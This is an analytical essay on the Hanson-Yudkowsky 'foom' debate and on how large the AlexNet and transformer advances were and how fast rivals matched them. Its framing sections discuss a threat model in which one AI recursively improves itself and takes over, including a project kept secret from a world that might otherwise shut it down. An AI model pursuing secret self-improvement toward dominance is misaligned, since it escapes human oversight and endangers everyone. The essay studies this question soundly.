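# Whether the major deep-learning breakthroughs were large leaps, and how quickly rivals matched them

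## The argument over lumpy innovation and what would test it

Progress in a technology is lumpy when a few large advances account for most of the gain, and smooth when many small ones do. In artificial intelligence (AI), the difference affects who will end up with the technology. A research team that made one very large advance and kept it to itself might pull far ahead of everyone else. If advances are mostly small, or if competitors soon get hold of the large ones, many teams should stay fairly close together, and powerful AI should arrive in many places at about the same time. Recent history offers some evidence, because AI has had at least five advances since 2012 that people in the field regularly call breakthroughs: the image-recognition program AlexNet, a network design called the transformer, the language model GPT-3, chat assistants trained on human feedback, and the "reasoning"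 models that began with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

All five belong to deep learning, the training of large neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat". Adjustable numbers called parameters determine which output a given input produces. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Training usually starts with random parameters and adjusts them over many examples, each time to make the outputs a little less wrong. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers compare finished systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with an agreed scoring method.

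### The debate of 2008

In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued about how AI would progress on a blog they shared. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, published the posts in 2013 as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, along with a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011.

Yudkowsky used the word "foom" for the fast, local rise he expected in the ability of one AI. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, though he later said that a rise lasting two years would still be fast enough for his argument. By "local" he meant that one system would get far ahead of everything else. The mechanism is a feedback loop that human researchers lack, since the AI programs they improve do not improve their brains in return. An AI good enough to do AI research could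 redesign itself, and the redesigned system would be better at the next redesign. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest from a bond, so that wealth compounds instead of growing in a straight line. He did not think anyone could calculate the path, but he expected the loop either to die out or to accelerate sharply, because a gentle climb would need diminishing returns of just the right strength.

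Hanson objected to the claim that foom would be "local". He too expected rapid change once machines could do most human work, but he expected it to happen across the whole world economy. Many AI systems, each good at some things, would trade knowledge and skills while total output grew at a much higher rate. Yudkowsky noticed that this was unusual, since most critics of foom objected to the speed. Later accounts can obscure this difference. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) describes Hanson as the gradualist of 2008 and the AI researcher Paul Christiano as the heir to that position. But Christiano's central forecast is about speed. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That forecast could turn out true or false whether the growth came from one project or many.

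Hanson opened the exchange with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve them again, and keep the results to itself until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals in 1968. Engelbart was one of the first to see that computer tools could help people build better computer tools, and he ran a skilled group devoted to doing so. The group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have saved it, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

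Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart lacked recursion, because a mouse does not change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code changes the thing that does the inventing. Hanson doubted that this would be enough. He estimated that going from an unimportant program to one that could take over the world would require about sixty doublings of ability, and Yudkowsky seemed to him to expect them in about a week. Yudkowsky said the figure was not his. He had in mind some years of ordinary work to reach a critical point, then a rise of perhaps a hundredfold to a millionfold to reach advanced nanotechnology, with more to follow.

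### Hanson's argument, premise by premise

The most compact version comes from a blog post of March 2018, in which Hanson said that he knew of one main reason to expect a single AI to dominate, namely that AI progress might be unusually lumpy. The argument against it runs as follows:

1. Most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances.
2. AI is no exception.
3. A team can jump far ahead of the others only by finding an unusually large advance.
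4. So a jump of that kind by any one team is unlikely.

Hanson bases his claim about innovation in general on what he describes as a vast research literature. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he gave the example of railway locomotives. A chart of the best engine available at each date since about 1800 has some jumps, but the biggest make up a small part of the total rise. He argued that a big idea usually needs many small matching ideas before it works well, so its benefit arrives gradually as people find them. He allows exceptions, including nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

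Yudkowsky rejects the premise that AI follows the same pattern. He held that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, the overall design of a mind, and that architecture depends mostly on deep insights. His favourite evidence was that the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet humans build things that chimpanzees cannot. Hanson thought minds were more like cities, with so many interdependent parts that nobody knows enough to redesign the whole at once. A passage from his book *The Age of Em*, reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), lists fifteen considerations supporting his side. Two of them are that high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to performance in sixty years of AI research, and that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. Both claims describe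 AI research up to 2016, and there has been a good deal more since.

Yudkowsky and Hanson have already applied their theories to one breakthrough. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games and surpassed its predecessors. Yudkowsky took it as strong evidence for his side because it played better without the accumulated human knowledge of Go. Hanson answered that one big earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed. He said that two big lumps in a row would change his view more, as would signs that citations in machine learning were unusually concentrated on a few papers. In the later interview he agreed that AlphaGo, the earlier program in the series, was a lump, but thought it was no bigger than others in seventy years of computing.

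Hanson's reply is fair as far as it goes, but the general pattern can prove little about foom. "Most of the value lies in small advances" describes the bulk of a distribution, while foom would come from its extreme tail, and a single case would be enough. Someone can accept the point about locomotives and still think that AI holds one advance on the scale of the nuclear bomb. The premises support a low probability of foom, and Hanson claims no more than that. AI Impacts recorded him saying that foom was not a "zero probability scenario", only one that people overestimate.

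A comment under the 2018 post raises a different objection, that small advances in knowledge can produce a large jump in performance if a technology does not work at all until the last piece is in place. Many small improvements led to the first nuclear bomb, but none added to the explosive yield by itself, and the yield went from zero to 22 kilotons when the parts came together. Hanson could reply, though he does not do so there, that when the pieces are small and widely available, other teams are probably close to completing the set too, so they may soon catch up with the winner.

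Hanson's least defended premise is that only a large advance can put a team far ahead, and his own earlier writing counts against it. In November 2008 he listed fifteen factors that make the best competitor in a race outrun the rest. Dependence on a few crucial design choices was one, but the list also included unequal resources and cumulative advantage, where winning one round helps a team win the next. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list, added recursion, and said he focused mostly on recursion and cumulative advantage. A project could therefore get far ahead through a long run of modest gains, provided that each gain helped produce the next and its rivals did not get the same gains.

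Hanson made that proviso explicit in early 2023, when he restated his case amid the alarm over ChatGPT. He wrote that a runaway project would have to prevent other projects from using its key innovation throughout the period of explosive growth. The system would also need to manage enormous internal coordination and be a full agent with plans and goals rather than a tool. He had already raised the issue of secrecy in *The Age of Em*, where he described believers in foom as thinking that one team could find a powerful set of innovations and keep it secret for long enough. His position, which one can call the distributed-innovation argument, therefore rests on the claims that advances are mostly small and that rivals soon share the large ones. It could survive if either claim proved false.

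### Size of the step and time held

The word "lumpy" tends to blur these two supports. People who call AlphaGo Zero a lump mean that it was a big improvement, while those who worry about lumps expect that somebody will own one. Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) also distinguishes lumpy innovation from lumpy tasks, where one system does a wide range of jobs instead of many separate services doing one job each. A dozen firms could each sell a very general system, so a model's breadth is weak evidence about foom.

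Size and time held can vary independently. Take an imaginary laboratory as the originator, the organisation that first has the advance:

- The laboratory discovers a training method that doubles its score on every benchmark. It publishes the details, and five competitors have the same scores by the end of the year. The step was large and its originator held it briefly.
- The laboratory discovers the same method, says nothing, and nobody else comes upon it for four years. The step was large and its originator held it for a long time.
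- An engineer finds a way to cut training costs by two per cent and mentions it at a conference, and within a month everybody uses it. Here a small step spread at once.
- The engineer keeps the two per cent trick in the company's private code, where it stays for a decade. A small step stayed at home, and hardly anyone outside would notice.

Local takeoff needs a large step that stays with its originator. One private two per cent improvement matters little by itself, but a thousand of them multiply to a factor of several hundred million, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by compound interest on improvements. A large step that competitors match within a year would count against Hanson's view that AI advances are small, but not against his forecast of a world with many comparable AI systems.

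How long a project must keep its lead depends on how fast its AI grows. A one-month lead would be ample if an AI could go from obscurity to dominance over a weekend, but if that took two years, the project would have to stay ahead for the full two years. Near the end of his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson remarked that if a two-year foom became visible after one year, the world would have a year in which to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". A measured lag of, say, eight months therefore rules out only the slower versions of local takeoff, and only if it holds in future.

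Each man also had a theory about whether advances would spread. Yudkowsky expected improvements to stay within the project that made them, because AI projects in 2008 used such different designs that neither a program's learned content nor a change to its code was of much use in another program. He thought an AI would find it far easier to modify itself than to sell the modification to a system built on other principles. He made an exception for major general insights, which might be worth trading, and said he was reasoning from the state of the field at the time. His case is weaker to the extent that competing developers now build on the same design.

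Hanson argued from economic history that the gap between winners and losers has narrowed. All life on Earth descends from a single form that seems to have wiped out every trace of its competitors, whereas farming and industry left a much smaller gap. He attributed this change mainly to information leaking more easily, helped by shared standards. In *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), he made the same point about the three great accelerations in growth, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each time, he said, the gains were distributed more equally. Three events are a small sample, and Hanson himself called the resulting guide "useful if weak".

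### Measuring how long an advance stays with its originator

The two most important measures of time here are the public lag and the private lead. The public lag is the time between the originator's public demonstration of an advance and a rival's public match. The private lead is the time during which the originator had the advance and its rivals did not, including any period before release. Yudkowsky's scenario depends on the private lead, since an AI that improves itself in secret has no release date.

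It also matters whether catching up means replicating a system or matching it. Replicating a system means rebuilding it from its description, with nearly the same design and performance. Matching it means reaching the same performance by any method. A team may match a system without knowing how it works, and a team that could replicate it may prefer to build something better.

Ben Cottier drew finer lines in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), a set of case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models. By diffusion he means the spread of trained models, code, data and ideas from one developer to another. He studied four routes:

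- Open publication: the original authors make the thing public, or allow someone else to.
- Replication: another team trains a model from random parameters, with an identical architecture, and comes within two per cent of the original on the same benchmarks.
- Incremental research: a team makes a relatively small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result.
- Multiple discovery: two teams arrive at the same idea or result independently.

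Strictly speaking, nothing diffuses in a multiple discovery, but Cottier includes it because it helps show what difference a decision to publish made. If a competitor would have had the idea within two months anyway, secrecy would have gained the originator two months. He left out theft and leaks by staff, which did not seem to play a part in the cases he studied.

Developers can also publish a model's parameters, or weights. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so releasing one gives a finished system to people who could never have afforded to train it. Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. A follower can learn this way from a model whose parameters are secret, as long as it can query the model or otherwise obtain its answers. If a project keeps its model and research entirely secret, rivals can't distill the model unless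 its outputs leak, and they have no paper to replicate or extend. Of these routes, multiple discovery is the most dependable way to match such a project.

To see how much the choice of measure matters, suppose a company called Alder finishes training a new model in January and keeps it secret until July, when it announces the model and publishes a description. A competitor, Birch, has been working on a different design. It finishes a model with the same benchmark score in September, announces it in October, and puts the parameters online the following January. A university group, Cedar, tries to copy Alder's model exactly for research and gets within two per cent two years after Alder's announcement.

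| What one measures | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public lag, counting any match | Alder's announcement, July | Birch's announcement, October | 3 months |
| Time to an open-weight match | Alder's announcement, July | Birch's parameters online, January | 6 months |
| Private lead | Alder finishes training, January | Birch finishes training, September | 8 months |
| Time to replication | Alder's announcement, July | Cedar's copy, July two years later | 24 months |

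A writer could accurately report three months to argue that AI advances spread quickly, or twenty-four months to argue that they spread slowly. The relevant figure for local takeoff is eight months, because Birch's model ended Alder's monopoly on that level of ability whether or not Birch knew how Alder's model worked. Cedar's twenty-four months are better evidence of the cost of training and the supply of skilled engineers than of anybody's lead.

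Even the eight-month figure can mislead, because Alder will have kept working and may have a better model internally by September. Birch would then have matched Alder's January model but still be as far behind as before. If the lag stays at eight months, Alder keeps its lead, and the value of that lead depends on how much models improve in eight months.

Whether a competitor seems to have caught up also depends on the test. Once two models both answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, the benchmark can no longer distinguish them, and a competitor that still trails on harder questions may appear to have caught up. The research group Epoch AI addresses this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks of different difficulty into a single score for each model. Researchers can then measure how many months passed before a second developer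 reached a given score. These comparisons normally use release dates. Developers seldom disclose when a model finished training, so outsiders can usually work out the lag between public releases but have to estimate how far ahead a developer was with unreleased models.

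## AlexNet and image recognition, 2011 to 2015

AlexNet is the easiest of the five advances to measure because the organisers of an annual contest scored image-recognition programs on the same task for several years before and after it. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, built AlexNet in 2011 and 2012 with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. The program names the main object in a photograph, choosing from a thousand categories.

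The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li started in 2006. Her group gathered online pictures and paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to label them. Li launched the contest in 2010 hoping for a breakthrough, but the best programs improved only marginally over the first two rounds, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025). In 2012 the contestants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled pictures, and the organisers tested them on 100,000 new ones. A program could make five guesses per picture, and its error rate was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong.

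### How the network worked

AlexNet is a convolutional network, a kind of neural network that applies small filters across an image. A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Each filter in AlexNet's first layer has 363 weights, covering a patch 11 pixels wide and 11 high in three colours. The program multiplies each number in a patch by the corresponding weight and adds up the results. The total is high where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge between dark and light. The program then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation, until it has a map of where that pattern occurs.

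The first layer has 96 filters, so it produces 96 maps. Filters in the second layer run over those maps instead of the pixels, which lets them respond to combinations of edges, such as corners. Later layers respond to combinations of those patterns. After some layers, max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of a map, so a small shift in an object's position has little effect on the result. The five convolutional layers are followed by three ordinary ones, in which every unit connects to every unit in the previous layer. The last layer gives a probability for each category. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the filters' weights, along with the rest of the network's 60 million parameters.

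Reusing a filter at every position greatly reduces the number of parameters. AlexNet's whole first layer needs about 35,000, whereas a single unit connected to every pixel would need 150,000.

Krizhevsky also needed to train such a large network quickly and stop it from memorising its training pictures. For speed he used rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Many earlier networks used an S-shaped curve that flattens out for large inputs, which slows training because training follows the curve's slope. In a test on a smaller network, the version with rectified units reached a given training error six times faster.

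AlexNet used dropout to avoid memorising its training pictures. For each picture, the program switched off a random half of the units in two of the last layers, so no unit could rely on particular other units.

Krizhevsky trained the network on graphics cards, which chip makers developed for video games and which can do many multiplications at once. The network needed more memory than one card had, so he split it across two. The cards, which cost about $500 each at launch, were in a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. Training took five to six days.

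Almost every part of AlexNet predated it. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams had popularised backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting the weights, in 1986. Soon afterwards Yann LeCun used it to train convolutional networks that read handwritten digits. Vinod Nair and Hinton had tried rectified linear units in 2010, and Hinton's group had published dropout in July 2012, three months before the contest results. Krizhevsky had already written cuda-convnet, a program that trained convolutional networks on a graphics card, using much smaller pictures. The team's main additions were the network's size, the engineering that made that size possible, and the decision to try all of this on ImageNet.

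### The 2012 result

The Toronto entry had an error rate of 16.4%. The runner-up had 26.2%, slightly worse than the 25.8% that had won the year before. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015), the organisers' account of the contest, gives these figures. Many retellings give AlexNet's error rate as 15.3%, but that was a second Toronto entry, which also trained on ImageNet pictures from outside the contest's set, so 16.4% is the fairer comparison with the other teams.

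Both entries averaged the predictions of several networks. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) reported in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that one network had an error rate of 18.2%, and five averaged together had 16.4%. Their two-card network had an error rate 1.2 percentage points lower than one with half as many filters on a single card. Rescaling each unit's output relative to its neighbours' lowered the error by 1.2 points, and letting the pooling neighbourhoods overlap lowered it by 0.3. With the 1.8 points from averaging, these gains total 4.5 of the 9.8 points between AlexNet and the runner-up, although gains measured separately need not add up. This part of the margin fits Hanson's view that a big idea needs many small ones before it works well. But AlexNet would probably still have won by about five points without any of these four improvements.

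### How large the jump was

The research group AI Impacts has a standard way to measure jumps of this kind. It takes the rate of progress before a new record and works out how many years of progress at that rate the record represents. Under the rules in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers then subtract the time that actually passed since the last record. For AlexNet the calculation goes like this:

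- Between 2010 and 2011 the best error rate fell from 28.2% to 25.8%, or 2.4 points in a year.
- AlexNet took it from 25.8% to 16.4%, a fall of 9.4 points.
- At 2.4 points a year, that fall would have taken 3.9 years.
- It took one year, so AlexNet arrived about three years early.

Cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% is harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%, so AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* repeats the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate and again with one divided by the error rate. The jump came to four years on the first scale and six on the second. All three results, including the original one, fall short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires to call a jump substantial. For comparison, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) reports that nuclear weapons brought a jump of about seven thousand years in the energy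 released per weight of explosive.

That verdict is weaker than it sounds, partly because AlexNet could not have passed the test on the plain error rate. Even a program with no errors would have counted as only 9.75 years early. To reach ten years on the other two scales, AlexNet would have needed an error rate of just under 10% on one and about 13% on the other. The prior trend also rests on a single interval between two contests. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been one percentage point higher, the three-year jump would have been more than six years, and if it had been one point lower, the jump would have been about a year and a half. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". The test does rule out anything resembling the nuclear case, but it does little to distinguish a modest jump from a big one.

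The later contests give more to go on. The figures up to 2014 are from Russakovsky and colleagues.

| Contest | Winner | Error rate | Reduction from previous winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and University of Illinois | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (Toronto) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% | 43% |
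| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.6% | 46% |

The 2014 and 2015 winners each removed a larger share of the remaining error than AlexNet had. Going by the last column alone, a reader might pick 2015 as the breakthrough year. But 2012 was unusual because the yearly reduction rose from 9% to over a third, then stayed near or above that level as more teams worked on the same kind of network. Much of AlexNet's importance therefore lies in the progress it started, which can't be measured by comparing a single result with earlier ones.

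Microsoft's 152-layer ResNet also beat the best recorded human score. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports an error rate of about 4.5% for a single ResNet, compared with 5.1% for the better of two people who had practised the task. The winning error rate of 3.6% came from combining several networks.

### Who matched it, and when

Eighteen teams entered the classification contest in 2013, and nine of them beat 16.4%. The public lag was therefore at most about a year, though it can't be measured much more finely because the contest was annual. The winner was Clarifai, a new company founded by Matthew Zeiler, who had just finished a doctorate at New York University.

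Google seems to have been faster. Rosenberg, an engineer on the company's image-search team, writes in *Improving Photo Search* (2013) that Google built and trained models similar to the Toronto ones on its own software. On Google's test pictures, these models had twice the average precision of the other methods the team had tried. Google then acquired the rights to the technology and launched a photo-search product, all in a little over six months. If Rosenberg gives the events in order, Google had working imitations before the purchase became public in March 2013, five months after the contest. He gives no ImageNet score for them, so his account shows that others could quickly rebuild the method, but not that the imitations equalled the 16.4% error rate.

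The Toronto team's private lead before the contest was probably short as well. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network, so he can't have had the winning version for long before he presented it in October 2012.

AlexNet was easy to copy because the team published a detailed paper at once, a student could afford the hardware, and anyone could download the ImageNet pictures. Some of the code, cuda-convnet, was public too, and *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) cited its web address in January 2013. Later that year Yangqing Jia, then at the University of California, Berkeley, released Caffe, a free software package. It soon came with a trained network of nearly the same design as AlexNet, so a newcomer could start from a working system without training one.

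The original code behind the 2012 result stayed private until March 2025, when the Computer History Museum published it after five years of negotiation with Google, which owned it. By then programmers had long been using recreations based on the paper, many of them also named AlexNet. As far as anyone can tell from the contest results, owning the code exclusively for twelve years gave Google no lead over its rivals in image recognition.

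Google won the 2014 ImageNet classification competition with GoogLeNet, which had a top-5 error rate of 6.7%. A group at Oxford University came second with 7.3%, using a different and simpler design. Both teams had advanced well beyond AlexNet, and neither had any reason to replicate it exactly.

### Earlier and parallel work

At least one other laboratory was using much of AlexNet's method before AlexNet appeared. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, January 2011) described convolutional networks trained on graphics cards at a Swiss institute in Lugano. The networks had the best published results on three standard collections of small pictures, including an error rate of 19.51% on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of object.

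The Swiss group then began winning contests. Its leader, Jürgen Schmidhuber, lists four successive wins between May 2011 and September 2012 in *2011: DanNet triggers deep CNN revolution* (2021), and writes that the system had a monopoly for a while. In one contest, to recognise German traffic signs, the Swiss program made fewer errors than people, who got 1.19% of the signs wrong. Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in who gets credit, but the January 2011 report is not in dispute, and the Toronto team cited his group's work in their paper. In a survey of the field, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Schmidhuber himself called such networks "not a breakthrough in the scientific sense", since they combined older methods with faster hardware.

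Hsu argues that these wins did not change computer vision because the Swiss results were on smaller sets of pictures. That seems historically right, but it doesn't settle how much harder ImageNet was. A network that sorts large photographs into a thousand categories needs more memory and many more parameters, which increase the risk of memorising the training images. Splitting the network across two graphics cards dealt with the memory problem, and dropout reduced memorising. Still, two groups had independently trained convolutional networks on graphics cards by 2011, so that part of the advance was a multiple discovery. If Krizhevsky had never tried ImageNet, someone else would probably have done so within a year or two, although nobody can check this.

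Speech recognition is a parallel case, but a less independent one. In 2012 researchers from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published a joint account of their results with deep neural networks. On one standard set of recorded telephone conversations, the share of words the software got wrong fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, a reduction of about a third, which is close to AlexNet's in proportion. The four organisations had the technique at nearly the same time, but they had not each invented it. Hinton's students were training networks for speech before they had any success with photographs, and some of them took the method to the companies as interns. The computer scientist Ed Lazowska told *Wired* that Microsoft's live translation of spoken English into Chinese, demonstrated in late 2012, was one of many things Hinton's work had made possible (reposted by the University of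 Washington, 2013).

The Swiss networks are evidence that deep learning for images had more than one origin. The speech work mainly shows how quickly a method can spread when researchers bring it to new workplaces. The Toronto team's claim to have been first is solid only for large-scale photograph recognition.

### The sale to Google

Days after the AlexNet paper came out, Kai Yu, a researcher at the Chinese technology company Baidu, wrote to Hinton, and Baidu offered $12 million to hire the three inventors for a few years. Hinton asked whether he could seek other offers. According to *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021), he set up DNNresearch, a company with three employees and no products, and auctioned it by email from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe in December 2012. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a little-known London start-up.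 Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million and chose Google, because he cared more about where the research would go than about getting the highest price.

Google got the rights to the code and hired the three people who knew best how to make such networks work, but it could not buy exclusive use of the method, which was already in print. According to the University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*, Hinton's two students moved to Google, while Hinton divided his time between the company and the university. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told MIT Technology Review that the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models a hundred times bigger than anyone else's.

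The auction also alerted the losing bidders to how much deep learning would matter. Yu believed that Baidu's management had learned this from the bidding. Microsoft, which dropped out at about $22 million, won the ImageNet contest three years later.

Sutskever left Google at the end of 2015 to co-found OpenAI, which later built GPT-3, ChatGPT and o1. Krizhevsky left in 2017 and Hinton in 2023.

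## The transformer, 2017 to 2020

Google bought its expertise in image recognition, but its own staff made the next large advance. In June 2017, eight researchers published the transformer, a network design for translating text that they had developed at Google. Almost every large language model since then has used it, including those of Google's competitors. Google released the method and the code together, so the transformer is a good test of how long an originator stays ahead when it withholds nothing.

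### The trouble with recurrent networks

In 2016 the best neural translation programs were mostly recurrent networks. A recurrent network takes in a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers called the hidden state. If x is the current word and h the hidden state, each step computes

h(t) = f(x(t), h(t − 1)),

where training determines f. The network therefore can't start on the tenth word until it has finished the nine before it. A graphics card's ability to do many multiplications at once therefore goes largely to waste. Distance causes trouble too, because anything the network needs to retain about the first word has to survive every later update.

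Early translation networks made the second problem worse. One half, the encoder, compressed the whole English sentence into a single fixed-length list of numbers, and the other half, the decoder, had to produce the French from that list alone. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) removed this bottleneck with a mechanism it called attention. Before producing each French word, the decoder takes a weighted average of the encoder's states, with one weight for each English word.

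BLEU scores a machine's translation from 0 to 100 by how closely it overlaps with a human one. Attention raised the BLEU score of an otherwise similar network from 17.82 to 26.75. Moses, a conventional program that translated phrase by phrase, still scored higher, at 33.30. Much of that gap came from rare words, since the network's vocabulary was limited to 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, a version trained for longer scored 36.15, against 35.63 for Moses. But both halves of the network were still recurrent, so training was as sequential as before.

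### How self-attention works

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrence and kept the attention. In self-attention, the words of a sentence take weighted averages of one another. The network multiplies each word's list of numbers by three tables of trained weights, which gives the word three new lists, its query, key and value. One word's query and another word's key determine how much the second word affects the first. The value is what the second word then contributes. The formula is

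Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V,

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the number of entries in each query and key.

In the phrase "river bank flooded", the network must compute a new list for "bank", which could mean the edge of a river or a place that lends money. Suppose d is 4 and the query for "bank" is (1, 2, 0, 1). To score a word, the network multiplies this query by the word's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results. It divides each score by √4, which is 2. The softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to each of the divided scores and divides each result by their total, so that the weights add up to one.

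| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| bank | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (5, 5) |
| flooded | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (8, 0) |

The new list for "bank" is the weighted average of the three values, or about (8.6, 1.2). If the first entry stood for water and the second for money, "bank" would have shifted from an even split to mostly water. In a real network, the entries rarely have such clear meanings, and training determines all of them.

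"River" and "flooded" get new lists in the same way, each with its own query. No calculation depends on the result of another, so a graphics card can compute all nine scores at once. Any two words are also one step apart, no matter how long the sentence is.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the lists. If the entries are independent random numbers with variance 1, a score has variance d before this division. Very large scores would put nearly all the weight on one word. Small adjustments would then hardly change the result, and training would stall.

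The full design repeats the operation in six encoder layers and six decoder layers, and in the standard version each layer runs eight sets of queries, keys and values in parallel. The averaging ignores word order, so the network adds a code for each word's position. During training, the program already has the correct translation, so the decoder can process all its words together, with a mask that hides the later words from each position. In use, the decoder produces one word at a time.

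Comparing every word with every other takes much more computation as the text gets longer. For a sentence of n words, each represented by a list of d numbers, the work in a self-attention layer grows with n²d, while in a recurrent layer it grows with nd². With 50 words and lists of 512 numbers, self-attention needs about a tenth as much arithmetic as a recurrent layer. At 5,000 words it needs about ten times as much.

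### The translation results

Vaswani and colleagues trained their networks on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 graphics cards. The smaller version took twelve hours and the larger one three and a half days. They compared both with earlier systems on two standard tests. Some of the earlier systems were ensembles, which combine several networks.

| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Training compute, English–German (FLOP) |
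|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (Google, September 2016) | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| MoE (Google, January 2017) | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S (Facebook, May 2017) | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, smaller | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, larger | 28.4 | 41.0 or 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

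In translation into German, the smaller transformer beat every earlier system, using about a twenty-third of the compute of the best ensemble, but in translation into French it scored below all of them. The larger transformer's French score is uncertain because Vaswani and colleagues reported 41.0 in the conference version of their paper and 41.8 in the results table of the online version. If the lower figure is correct, the larger transformer beat the single networks but not Facebook's ensemble.

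The method that AI Impacts applied to AlexNet gives very different answers here, depending on which systems are compared. Among single networks, the best German translation score rose by 1.43 points between September 2016 and January 2017. At that rate, the transformer's further gain of 2.37 points would have taken six to seven months, but it took five. Among all systems, including ensembles, the record had risen by only 0.06 points in eight months. At that rate, the transformer's gain over that record would have taken almost 23 years. Each estimate rests on only two earlier results, so neither is very reliable. Translation scores also don't measure most of what made the design valuable. It trained quickly and kept improving as networks grew, and researchers have since credited it with a large share of the efficiency gains in language models.

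Many of the transformer's parts came from earlier work, including dropout from Hinton's group and shortcut connections from ResNet, the 2015 ImageNet winner. In tests on the smaller version, removing dropout lowered the score by 1.2 points, and using one set of queries, keys and values instead of eight lowered it by 0.9. Jakob Uszkoreit, who proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, recalls that early versions only matched the best recurrent systems until Noam Shazeer joined and wrote a new implementation. This history supports Hanson's claim that a big idea needs many small matching ones.

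Other groups were also close to the transformer's design. Uszkoreit and three colleagues had published a network based on attention without recurrence in 2016, and several teams had used self-attention alongside recurrent layers. Facebook's ConvS2S had replaced recurrence with convolutions a month before the transformer appeared. The transformer was new in being a whole, working translation system that relied on self-attention alone.

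### From Google to everyone else

Google's private lead was short. The team sketched the design in 2016, had its decisive results in spring 2017, submitted the paper in May and put it online in June. The paper linked to the software package Tensor2Tensor, which contained the team's code, so other researchers could run the system without rebuilding it. In November 2017, about five months after the paper went online, researchers at the software company Salesforce matched its translation result, reporting 28.9 on the German test with a modified transformer.

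Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the inventors of AlexNet, knew members of the transformer team from his years at Google. He suggested that a colleague, Alec Radford, try the transformer. Radford had already trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews, a project that could use a better network. In June 2018 OpenAI published GPT, which used only the decoder half of the transformer. Radford and his colleagues trained it to predict the next word in several thousand books, then trained it a little more for each language task.

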